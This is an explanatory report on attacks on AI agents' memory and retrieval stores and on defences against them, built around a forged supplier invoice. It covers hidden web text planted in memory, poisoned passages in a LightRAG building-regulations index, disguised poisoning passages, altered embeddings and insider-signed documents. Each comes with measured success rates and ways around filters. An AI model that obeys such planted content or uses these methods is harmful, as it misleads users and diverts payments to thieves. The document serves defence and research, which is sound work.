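The security company Forcepoint describes a case much like the forged invoice, as reported in TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026). An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text on the page names "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider, and the assistant saves this as a fact about the organisation. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends ABC Travel Support.

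That case is a scenario, but researchers have measured similar attacks. In MINJA, an attack presented at a 2025 conference, the attacker has no access to the memory store and only sends the agent ordinary queries, which lead the agent to save a poisoned record. The attack got its records into memory more than 95% of the time and achieved the attacker's goal more than 70% of the time. According to TechRadar, a later paper describes these conditions as idealised. The models tested, such as GPT-4o-mini, are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

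Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, the type of source, a risk score and whether a user has confirmed it. If a new memory contradicts an old one, the system holds the new one until the user decides. This would catch the account ending in 902 if the agent already had Harrow's real account in memory. It would not help with a new supplier, because there would be no earlier memory to contradict.

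Microsoft's guidance on agent memory is stricter about payments, advising companies to keep payment data out of memory altogether. It also advises them to avoid creating memories automatically from untrusted sources and to label every entry with its source, identity and time. For accounts payable, keeping account numbers out of memory is the simplest protection in this section. As long as the agent takes Harrow's account number from the supplier register, a false note in memory does not by itself redirect the money.

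Memory systems also merge their notes to save space, and this can destroy the link to the source. The agent OpenClaw merges entries from many sessions in a step called dreaming. According to the project's design plan, after one such cycle there is no reliable way to trace memory text back to the sessions it came from. The plan proposes recording the sources when the agent writes an entry, so that an administrator can later delete everything derived from a given person, session or type of source.

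OpenClaw's documentation also describes a filter that drops untrusted entries before they reach the merging model. Once the agent receives a result from the network, every message it writes for the rest of that turn counts as untrusted for memory. But the filter does not stop a tool with file access from writing to the memory files directly, so a company would have to restrict those tools too.

### Poisoning a building-regulations assistant

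The most detailed evidence on the sixth premise comes from a November 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026). The thesis describes attacks on and defenses for an assistant that answers questions about British building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

LightRAG, the open-source program behind the assistant, retrieves passages like any RAG system, but it also builds a knowledge graph, a network of things and the relations between them. During indexing, a language model picks out things such as "escape stair" from each passage and writes short descriptions of them and their relations. If several documents mention the same thing, LightRAG merges the descriptions. When someone asks a question, LightRAG puts both passages and descriptions into the model's context.

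The test index held two long official documents, split into 850 passages. LightRAG had extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations from them. The benchmark had 150 questions, 93 of them about life safety. The hypotheses and pass marks were registered before the first attack. An attack counted as successful only if the answer left out the correct value, included the attacker's value and was not a refusal.

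#### Four attacks

- *Text poisoning* added up to five false passages per question, each beginning with the question itself so that the search would find it. With five passages it succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions.
- *Graph poisoning* added passages designed to create false relations around things that several parts of the rules share. It succeeded on 22 of the 150, although the registered prediction was that it would do better than text poisoning.
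- *False amendments* announced that a 2026 booklet had changed a value. In three cases, tested 18 times in all, every answer repeated the false amendment.
- *An adaptive attacker* rewrote the poison with knowledge of the defences, and gained nothing.

Even one false passage reached the model every time. Adding more raised the attack's success rate from about 13% to 24%, apparently because false passages then made up a larger share of the evidence. With five false passages, about 60% of the answers lacked the correct value, so the attack often did damage without planting the false value.

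The scoring rule did not count any of the false amendments as a success. A typical answer gave the correct stair width of 800 mm but added that the 2026 booklet had replaced it with 900 mm, so a builder would use the wrong width.

#### Three defences in eight combinations

The first defence, a manifest filter, ranked retrieved passages by several signals, including whether the source file's hash was in a manifest of official documents. The graph check compared numbers in the graph with a table of 145 correct values and removed relations that contradicted it. The citation check used a small model to test whether the cited evidence supported each sentence of an answer, and replaced the answer with a cautious one if it did not.

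He ran all eight combinations against the graph attack, asking each of 72 poisoned questions three times. To pass, a combination had to cut the attack success rate to 7.9% or less, half the rate without a defence.

| Defences switched on | Attacks that succeeded | Poisoned questions refused | Poisoned questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% |
| Manifest filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% |
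| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% |
| Citation check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% |
| Manifest filter and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% |
| Manifest filter and citation check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% |
| Graph check and citation check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% |

Six of the seven defended versions passed, but four passed by refusing 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions. With all three defences on, no attack succeeded, but the assistant gave fewer correct answers than with no defence. The citation check cut accuracy on unpoisoned questions by 58 to 74 percentage points.

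An assistant that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a company comparing products should also ask for the refusal rate and the accuracy on ordinary questions. Defenses also need to be tested in combination, because the manifest filter raised the share of correct answers by 43.5 points on its own but by only 14.8 points when the citation check was already on.

These results don't rule out citation checks in general. LightRAG cites whole files, so the checker compared each sentence with many unrelated passages and could rarely confirm it. In the main test, the checker never found that the evidence contradicted an answer. The graph check had no measurable effect, partly because the poisoned text contained false statements about where a rule applies, which a table of numbers cannot contradict.

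#### The way around the manifest filter

The manifest filter did not measurably reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. The estimated change was zero, and the margin of error stayed within the registered limit of five points, though by only 0.36 points. Accuracy fell by 32 points in a version that used a different search path through the graph, so the result depends on the settings. The result also follows partly from the design, because every official passage got the same bonus for being in the manifest, which could not change the order of those passages.

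The filter kept out every false passage, but a few attacks still succeeded, and none of the resulting answers cited a false passage. In the thesis's logs of the full model input for two of these questions, the false claim always appeared in the graph descriptions and never in the passages. LightRAG had already copied the claim into the descriptions during indexing, and the descriptions had no record of which document they came from, so the filter had no source to check.

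A second experiment measured the same leak with a genuine document, a 2026 amendment. He indexed the amendment, left it out of the manifest, and asked 20 questions that depended on it. The assistant answered 17 correctly, compared with 16 when the amendment was in the manifest and 3 when it was not indexed. The amendment's wording was distinctive enough to trace for 16 of the 20 questions. For 14 of those, the wording reached the model through the graph descriptions, and for none did it arrive through the passages.

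Leaving out the honest amendment did no harm only because the filter had not really left it out. Under the definition of quarantine used earlier, a held document must make no difference to the answers, so the assistant should have scored about 3, as if the amendment did not exist. A working quarantine would therefore have produced 14 fewer correct answers, which the company would get back by releasing the amendment.

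The surest remedy is to check documents before indexing them, because indexing builds the graph. Where a company already has such a graph, deleting a recalled file's passages leaves its claims in the graph. Each description therefore needs a list of the documents behind it, and LightRAG would have to rewrite a merged description whenever one of those documents is recalled. Dropping the graph would close this route but would not stop text poisoning, which still cut accuracy on the targeted questions from 92% to 71% in a run without the graph or the defences.

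The model's confidence in its answers could not replace a provenance label. Of the answers it rated 5 out of 5 for confidence, 91% were correct without an attack, but only 62% were correct under text poisoning.

The experiment tested one version of one program, with one language model and two English documents that contain unusually many exact numbers. One person wrote the questions, ran the tests and analysed the results. The experiment tested the defences only against the graph attack, so it is unknown how well they would have stopped the text attack that succeeded 33 times. The adaptive attacker had only one try at each passage, so its failure is weak evidence that a persistent attacker would fail. The evidence for the leak through the descriptions comes from a small number of questions, but the leak follows directly from how LightRAG builds its graph and would probably occur in any system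 that merges text without recording sources.

### Signed embeddings

An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers (3,072 by default for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large), which the search compares with the numbers for the question. Someone who can write to the index could change a contract's embedding so that the agent no longer finds the contract. A hash of the original file wouldn't reveal this, because the file itself hasn't changed.

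*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed seven widely used systems for storing embeddings. The six that are databases had access controls, but none of the seven, by default, recorded where an embedding came from or checked whether it had changed. The study is mainly about an insider hiding stolen data in embeddings rather than poisoning, but both attacks depend on changing embeddings unnoticed. Statistical detectors caught many of the changes but did no better than chance against small rotations, which preserve the distances between embeddings.

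Wanger's remedy is VectorPin, a signature that ties each embedding to its text and to the model that produced it. In simplified form, for a passage p with embedding v,

s = Sign(secret key, (H(p), model name, H(v)))

Any later change to the numbers breaks the signature. Databases often round the numbers to save space, so the company would need to keep the exact originals for checking. The record should also include the model's name, because different models give different numbers for the same passage.

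Like a hash recorded on arrival, a VectorPin signature can be valid even if the invoice is forged, as Wanger acknowledges. But if the company has recorded which file each passage came from, the search software can still use the passage's hash to look up that file's release record before giving the passage to the agent.

### Tracing influence after a paraphrase

If nobody stored a list of sources, an investigator can try to reconstruct the links afterwards. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a tool that does this from an agent's logs. The company first lists its sources, such as incoming email, and the actions it cares about, such as sending money. NeuroTaint then builds a graph of everything the agent read, stored and retrieved. It saves the labels with each memory, so the graph can continue from one session to the next.

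For each action, NeuroTaint then looks for signs of an untrusted source that the graph connects to it.

1. It searches the action for a unique marker that it added to the source text when the agent read it.
2. It measures how much of the wording the two share. For a source d and an action's text a, the score is the length of their longest common subsequence divided by the length of the shorter text, and 0.15 is normally enough to count.
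3. It compares embeddings of the two texts, which can reveal a paraphrase with no shared wording.
4. It repeats this comparison with small pieces of the source, in case one planted sentence is lost in a long page.
5. If it finds nothing, it replaces the source with a neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action.

The first four checks would suit the account ending in 902, because it appears in the payment itself. The last check is for influence that doesn't appear in the payment, such as a note that Harrow's invoices need no approval. It relies on a model's guess about what the agent would have done.

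Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real influence from source to action. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. A detector based on FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, because it treated any path from a source to an action as evidence of influence. The comparison is a little unfair, because FIDES is meant to block risky actions in advance, which justifies more caution.

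In ten of the 13 misses, repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory had weakened the signal. NeuroTaint's detection rate was lowest on the memory system Mem0, where it found 7 of 10. The numbers are small, but the tool seems weakest on long-lived memories like the Harrow note, where a company would most need it.

False alarms would also matter more in daily use than in the test. Suppose an agent carries out 10,000 tasks and an untrusted source influences the action in 100 of them. At the measured rates, NeuroTaint would flag about 94 of those tasks and 792 harmless ones. Ordinary work might produce fewer false alarms, because many of those in the test came from deliberately confusing cases. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the scenarios flagged in the test, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real cases.

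NeuroTaint works on finished logs and does not block anything, so it could help staff find other payments affected by the forged invoice but would not stop the 14 April payment.

### Counting untrusted steps

Agent-Sentry, by contrast, decides while the agent is working. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, have the agent report where each value in a tool call came from, and build a graph from these reports. One of the things they measure is how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. For a value that came from retrieval c,

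depth = 0, if c is trusted
depth = 1 + the largest depth among the values used to make the retrieval c, if c is untrusted

Suppose the agent reads an unverified email, finds a file name in it, opens that file in a shared folder that outsiders can write to, and takes an account number from it. The account number has a depth of 2, whereas it would have a depth of 1 if it had been in the email itself. Sequeira and Iqbal treat a depth of 2 or more as the sign of a "laundered injection".

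The count would not catch the Harrow note, because the graph covers only a single run of the agent and so leaves out the invoice that the agent's colleague read in March. In April the account number would have a depth of 1 if the company treats memory as untrusted, and 0 if it treats memory as trusted. A company using this method should therefore treat memory as untrusted unless each note comes with its own list of sources.

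Depth is one of 17 measurements that a classifier uses to allow a tool call, block it or mark it as uncertain. The system checks an uncertain call against a list of values known from earlier legitimate work. If necessary, a language model then compares the call with the user's request. Sequeira and Iqbal's results are for the whole system and don't show how much depth contributes.

| Test | Attacks blocked | Legitimate runs allowed |
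|---|---|---|
| Their own benchmark of 5,380 runs | 96.8% | 96.4% |
| Runs from two existing benchmarks, with no training on them | 90.9% | 64.4% |

The system missed about 3% of attacks on familiar kinds of work and 9% on unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar work, it also stopped more than a third of legitimate runs. In many of those runs, the user had told the agent to take every detail from a file, as accounts-payable staff do when they ask an agent to pay an invoice. The paper's better headline figures, 94.3% and 95.1%, come from a version whose rules were fitted to the runs it was tested on.

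Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the agent's reports about its sources can be wrong and that an attacker may influence them. Agent-Sentry compares the reported sources with the retrieved text, which catches some false reports. The final check would also not reliably stop a fake invoice that differs from a real one only in its account number.

### Recording sources with each action

Investigators could avoid much of this reconstruction if payment records listed the sources behind them, but few systems keep such records in a form that outsiders could trust. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do. None of the benchmarks it catalogued tests the whole chain from source to action, and few of the works report logs that would reveal tampering. The review selected works by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may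 have missed some.

Some early proposals would fill this gap. A draft for an "Agent Action Capsule", published through the IETF, defines a signed record of a single agent action, even if the action was blocked. It builds on the SCITT design for transparency logs. *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) proposes adding fields to this record, three of which would help with a case like Harrow's.

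- A reference to the proof that someone authorised this particular action.
- A hash that fixes the state of the agent's memory when it made the decision.
- A yes-or-no statement that the decision used no quarantined memories.

An auditor could then discover that the company had permitted a payment and carried it out correctly, but based on a quarantined note. The "yes" in the last field is only a claim by the company that produced the record. To check it, an auditor needs access to the memory's provenance records, and Rampalli warns that even a record no one has tampered with can be dishonest.

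The record is also only as reliable as the labels it depends on. If the Harrow note lost its label on 5 March, it was never in quarantine, so the company could truthfully answer "yes" and the auditor could confirm it, even though the money had been stolen.

None of these proposals is a standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and doing so gives it no official standing. Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and Rampalli's expires on 6 January 2027. The capsule draft it builds on is still changing. Rampalli's text refers to version 01, but a recent revision at the IETF lists changes since version 05. Another draft from July, which covers provenance and access rules for agents' long-term memory, expires on 20 January (IETF, 2026). A company can use the fields in its own logs now, but it can't count on its suppliers' or auditors' software to read them.

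## Genuine sources with false contents

A document can pass every check described so far and still be wrong. For example, Harrow Pumps can sign an invoice that arrives by the expected route and that the agent reads accurately, even though the bank account listed on it belongs to a thief. The company's seventh premise rules this out by assuming that genuine sources send true contents.

### A hijacked mailbox, a dishonest clerk and an old price list

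Suppose a thief has the password to Harrow's billing mailbox. The thief reads the correspondence, waits until Harrow is about to bill for a large order, and sends an invoice with a different account number. The email has Harrow's real DKIM signature and takes the usual route, so it passes the email checks. If Harrow also signs its PDFs with a key held on a separate invoicing system, a thief who has only the mailbox cannot sign the false invoice, and the missing signature reveals the fraud. If Harrow's software instead signs every PDF sent from the mailbox, the false invoice gets a valid signature.

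A dishonest billing clerk at Harrow who is authorized to sign invoices can enter a friend's account number and sign, without stealing a password. Calling Harrow on the number on file can expose a fraud by someone who has broken into its mailbox, but the dishonest clerk may be the person who answers. An insider at the buyer could also commit fraud, such as whoever maintains the supplier register where the agent looks up Harrow's account number.

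A document can also mislead without anyone being dishonest. Harrow's March price list was correct until Harrow cut its prices in September. The file still has a valid signature and a release record, so in October the agent may use it to approve an invoice at the old price.

### Documents that were true once

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases from medicine, law, software and platform rules in which the correct answer to a question had changed. They asked models each question without any document, kept the questions a model answered correctly, and then gave it one outdated document. Without instructions to rely on the document, a Llama model switched to a wrong answer 30% of the time and a Qwen model 37% of the time. When instructed to follow the document, they switched 66% and 75% of the time. These tests used only about 50 questions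 per model. In GPT-5.5, a stronger model, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right.

Those models could at least give the right answer beforehand. A company's agent gets all its information about Harrow's prices from what it reads, which may be only an old price list.

Putting a date on a document helps little. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the cases and kept the document the same but changed the date of the question, so that the document was valid for one version of the question and outdated for the other. The models barely changed their answers. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, the two largest models switched their answers correctly in 47 to 50 of the 50 cases, while smaller models improved less. An agent can therefore make much better use of a price list marked "valid from 1 March to 31 August" than of one marked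 "1 March".

Similarity search doesn't solve the problem either. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that if a company amends a policy from 30 days to 60 days, both versions match a question about the policy almost equally well. In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), which tested four kinds of software change, plain RAG gave an outdated value 15% to 40% of the time when it had to answer. Removing old values from the store before the search reduced this to between 0% and 3%.

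Deleting everything old would cause errors of its own. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a negligence trial, where the relevant medical knowledge is what doctors knew at the time of the treatment. Similarly, if Harrow delivered pumps in August and billed for them in October, the old price may be the right one. The company can add a start and an end date to the release record of each price list, and have ordinary software choose the list for which

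start ≤ delivery date < end

If the contract fixes prices when the customer orders, the order date replaces the delivery date. The end date may be unknown when a price list first arrives, so someone has to add it when the next list arrives. The dates need as much care as the prices. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, favouring recent documents reduced wrong answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but incorrect dates could make the method favour the outdated document.

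### An insider who can sign

Patil (2026) proves in *RAGShield* that a defence that checks only signatures does nothing to stop an insider with a signing key. The paper considers a government assistant that answers questions about taxes and benefits.

1. The insider holds a valid signing key.
2. The insider takes a genuine document d and changes one number, producing d′.
3. The insider signs d′.
4. The defence finds a valid signature and admits d′.

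A system with no defence would also have admitted d′, so

attack success rate with signature checks = attack success rate with no defence

The result follows almost directly from the definitions. The signature still shows whose key signed d′, which helps investigators and may deter the insider. The proof applies only when one key is enough to sign a valid notice. If Harrow and the buyer agree to require signatures from both the billing clerk and the finance director for a change of bank account, the clerk alone cannot produce a valid notice.

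### A $50,000 change that embeddings miss

Some defences compare the embeddings of the retrieved passages and remove any that lie far from the rest or cluster suspiciously. Patil tested whether embeddings reveal a changed number. Raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 gave an embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the original, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. Patil tried 174 changes with two embedding models. Two of the three detection thresholds caught none of the changes, and the strictest caught one with one model and three with the other.

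A bound in the paper offers an explanation. Suppose that an embedding is the average of the vectors for a passage's n tokens, and that the number takes up t of them. If changing the number moves each of those t vectors by at most B, the average moves by at most

(t ÷ n) × B

For a two-token number in a passage of 200 tokens, this is 1% of B, regardless of how many dollars the change involves. The measurements are better evidence than the proof, because the proof treats the other tokens' vectors as fixed, while in modern embedding models changing one token also shifts the vectors of the tokens around it.

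RAGShield, the system that Patil proposes, compares the numbers themselves. Pattern-matching software turns each figure into a structured claim, such as

(standard deduction, single filer, 15,500, US dollars)

It then looks up the same item in a registry of claims from other sources. If three sources give $15,000 and none gives $15,500, it blocks the passage.

Patil tested this on 2,742 passages from five publications of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), using 86 figures that appeared in more than one passage and five false versions of each. Four versions raised the figure, by $1, $100, $500 or $1,000, and one lowered it by about 3%. RAGShield caught all 430 attacks. A filter based on embeddings missed 351, or about 82%. The 79% to 90% miss rate in the paper's abstract comes from separate tests, which used 100 attacks on a synthetic collection and included three published defences that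 Patil had rebuilt from their descriptions.

### Testing the 99.5% bound

Patil also derives a minimum chance of detecting a changed number. Recall is the share of real claims that the software finds, and precision is the share of its extracted claims that are correct. With k sources for the true value,

P(detection) ≥ recall × (1 − (1 − precision)ᵏ)

The software has to find the false number in the new document, and it must have read at least one of the k other sources correctly. With a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.833 and three sources,

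P(detection) ≥ 1.0 × (1 − 0.167³) ≈ 0.995

Cubing 0.167 is valid only if the software's mistakes on the three sources are independent. The same program reads three similar sentences, so if it misreads one, it may well misread them all. If it always misreads either all three or none, the bound falls from 99.5% to 83.3%. In one of Patil's tests, the registry held three correct sources, and the system detected 83.3% of the attacks. The exact match may be a coincidence, but the result is far below 99.5%.

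The recall of 1.0 comes from only 25 claims in ordinary government prose. Patil also tried to evade the software by writing numbers in other ways, such as "$15.5K" or a percentage of the previous year's figure, and succeeded in 43 of 139 attempts. With a recall of 96/139, the formula gives about 0.69. A simple remedy for invoices is to hold any whose total the software cannot read.

Patil also defines independent sources broadly, counting two sources as independent if they publish a figure through different channels, even if both repeat the same decision by the same agency. Comparing such sources is enough to catch someone who alters one copy, but not someone who alters the figure before the agency sends it out. In the IRS test, even two sections of one publication could count as separate sources, and an employee who can edit one section can probably edit the other.

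The attacks also suited the method. Patil built them and the registry from the same documents, using only figures that appeared at least twice, so the correct value was always available for comparison. The test left out the 113 figures that appeared only once. The total on a new Harrow invoice also appears only once, unless the company has an order or a delivery record to compare it with.

Genuine updates are harder to handle, because the first document with a new figure contradicts every older one. RAGShield keeps a calendar of when agencies normally announce changes, which for tax figures is October or November, and flags changes at other times. But in July 2025, Congress raised that year's standard deduction for single filers from $15,000 to $15,750, and such a calendar would have flagged the correct figure. An insider could also avoid the flag by waiting until November. Patil reports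 no false alarms on 100 harmless passages, but those passages contained no government figures, so the test doesn't show how often the system would block a real update.

A calendar wouldn't help with bank details, because suppliers change banks at any time of year. The company still has to hold each change and ask about it.

### Planting the answer in the document store

An insider can add new documents as well as altering old ones. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, name insiders as one route into a company's private document store. Their attack, which planted five passages per question, builds each passage from two parts:

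P = S ⊕ I

The text S makes the search find the passage, and the text I makes the model give the false answer. In the simplest version, S is just the question the attacker expects. For Harrow, S might be "What is Harrow Pumps' bank account?" and the text I might be a sentence giving the thief's account.

Later attacks needed fewer passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one per question. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also plants a single document, written as news of a change. The document states the old answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and names several authorities that supposedly confirm the new one. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions, depending on the model and the question set. PoisonedRAG, restricted to one passage, succeeded on 22% to 46%.

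Lu and colleagues tested the attack under conditions that were easy for the attacker, with four small models, no defences and, in one case, an index of fewer than 130 genuine passages. The format is still a concern for an accounts department, because an honest notice of new bank details has the same structure. It might say that Harrow used one account until its bank merged with another, and that both banks have confirmed the new account. The notice appears to cite three parties, but the company has only the author's word for what they said.

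*CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) returns to planting several documents, ten per question, but makes them harder to recognise. Earlier attacks usually copy the question into each passage, so a simple filter that looks for the question kept their success below 12%. CamoDocs leaves the question out, mixes false text with harmless text, and swaps some words so that the embeddings do not cluster. Averaged over the tested defences, it succeeded 61.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

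TrustRAG, the strongest of those defences, removes passages that cluster tightly or conflict with what the model learned in training. Jung and colleagues also tested it without an attack, on questions about fictional events that could not have been in any model's training data. It removed 91% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. A company could expect similar problems with its contracts, since Harrow's prices are not in a public model's training data either.

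Checking documents before indexing them keeps most strangers from planting such passages, but not employees, suppliers or anyone who has taken over their accounts.

### When false documents outvote true ones

Many defences assume that genuine documents outnumber false ones. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter leaves only genuine passages under certain conditions, including that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned. If the search returns ten passages, at most four may be poisoned, and an attacker who plants ten can exceed that limit.

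Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, built a defence with three layers and then reported how it failed.

1. A screen checks each document for signs of an attack, such as a copied question.
2. A trust score ranks the passages that the search returns. Provenance contributes 45% of the score, consistency 35% and relevance to the question 20%. Consistency measures how much of a passage's wording also appears in the other retrieved passages.
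3. Three models from different companies read the remaining passages and vote on the answer.

The defence cut the attack success rate from 79% to 1% against the original PoisonedRAG passages. Mohanty and colleagues then removed the copied question from each poisoned passage and gave it an ordinary title. All 500 passages got through the screen, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence. On a second set of questions, the rates were 85% with the defence and 86% without it.

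Once the screen fails, the trust score and the vote both fail too. The poisoned passages all support one false claim, so they tend to share wording and can get higher consistency scores than the genuine ones. On three question sets, Mohanty and colleagues found that this began when 21%, 25% and 56% of the retrieved passages were poisoned. They had expected it to take more than half.

The next table shows the results of controlling the number of poisoned passages among the five that the models could see. An agreement of 1 would mean all three models always gave the same answer.

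| Poisoned passages out of five | Attack success rate | Agreement among the models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when nearly all their answers were wrong. Different companies had trained them, but they were all reading the same false passages.

The defence failed despite its provenance score, even though the test favoured it. The planted passages carried the source label "POISONED", which lowered their trust score by 0.18 compared with passages from an unknown source. A real attacker would use an ordinary label and avoid the penalty.

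*Socrates-RAG* (2026) describes a different approach, ReliabilityRAG, which can give more weight to more reliable sources instead of counting every passage equally. This would help a company that has confirmed where its documents came from, but it would not help against false documents sent from a trusted supplier's hijacked mailbox, because they would get a high weight.

### When a second document adds evidence

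Suppose two documents in the company's files both list Harrow's account as ending in 902. They may be two pieces of evidence or one piece that somebody copied. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that it is impossible to tell which from the documents alone.

Take a yes-or-no question with even odds and two reports, each of which is right with probability p. Both reports say yes. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability that the answer is yes is simply p. If the reports are independent, it is

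p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.7, the copied reports give 0.70 and the independent ones about 0.845. The reports look identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both, and that answer will be off by at least 0.072 in one of them.

Bara also measured the effect with a language model, which read short memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. Bara combined the estimates into a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94% of the time. When Bara treated 32 estimates from the same memo as independent, the range became so narrow that it contained the true figure only 26% of the time. Treating 16 estimates as independent did no harm when each came from a separate memo.

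Reading one source several times does have some value. Let σ² be the variance of the source's own error and ν² the variance of the error that each reading adds. If the reading errors are independent, m readings together have a precision, the inverse of the variance, of

1 ÷ (σ² + ν²/m)

More readings reduce ν²/m but leave σ² unchanged. Running five extraction programs on Harrow's invoice may correct a misread digit. But if a thief typed the account number, the payment will go to the thief even if all five programs read it correctly. Running the same model five times helps even less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In Bara's test, the correlation between the model's reading errors was about 0.72.

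Provenance records can show whether two claims share a source. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) traces each claim back to its roots, the original sources that have no earlier source on record. Two claims u and v count as independent only if each has at least one recognised root and

Roots(u) ∩ Roots(v) = ∅

A company that stores a list of sources with every summary and note can run this test automatically. If a supplier form and a memory note both come from the same email, they count as one source. A claim that cannot be traced to a recognised original source cannot corroborate anything.

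Bara warns that claims with separate roots can still have an unrecorded common cause. A thief with access to Harrow's mailbox could email a false invoice, use the mailbox to reset Harrow's portal password, and upload a matching notice of new bank details. The records would show no common root for the email and the upload, although one thief produced both. Before changing payment details, the company should therefore ask whether one person or one stolen password could have produced all the evidence. A call to the number on file normally adds evidence that the mailbox thief could not have produced.

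### Controls on changed bank details

If the agent pays only to accounts in the supplier register, as in the FIDES example, a thief has to get the register changed. The company can then concentrate on checking those changes, which are much rarer than invoices.

No single control covers every dishonest person who might request or make a change.

| Control | Thief in Harrow's mailbox | Dishonest clerk at Harrow | Dishonest employee at the buyer |
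|---|---|---|---|
| Call the telephone number on file | Exposes the false request | May reach the clerk | Fails if that employee makes the call |
| Confirm with a second person at Harrow, by telephone | Exposes the false request | Works unless the two collude | Fails if that employee makes the call |
| Have one employee enter the change and another approve it | Little help if both rely on the email | Little help if both rely on the signed notice | Works if the second employee checks independently |
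| Ask the bank whether the account is in Harrow's name | Catches an account in another name | Catches an account in another name | Catches an account in another name |

The bank's check can miss an account opened by a company with a name very similar to Harrow's. It also doesn't show whether Harrow still uses an account that is in its own name.

None of these controls catches a false amount, so the buyer has to check the amount against its order and delivery record. The delivery record is useful only if warehouse staff counted the pumps themselves, because a number copied from Harrow's delivery note is still Harrow's claim.

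Public evidence on how much these controls reduce fraud is weak. Companies rarely publish how many false requests their telephone calls have stopped. Britain's biggest banks introduced a name check called Confirmation of Payee in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer one since October 2025, but neither rollout was a controlled trial. Banks changed other fraud measures and criminals changed their methods during the same years, so national fraud totals don't show the effect of name checks alone.

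A company can still work out how effective a control must be to cover its cost. Suppose it receives 40 requests a year to change a supplier's account, and an employee paid $50 an hour spends 15 minutes confirming each by telephone. The calls cost $500 a year. If a successful fraud costs $88,000, about the amount on the invoices of October 2026, the calls cover their cost if they prevent one fraud every 176 years. A company with 4,000 requests a year would spend $50,000 a year and would need to prevent one fraud about every 21 months.
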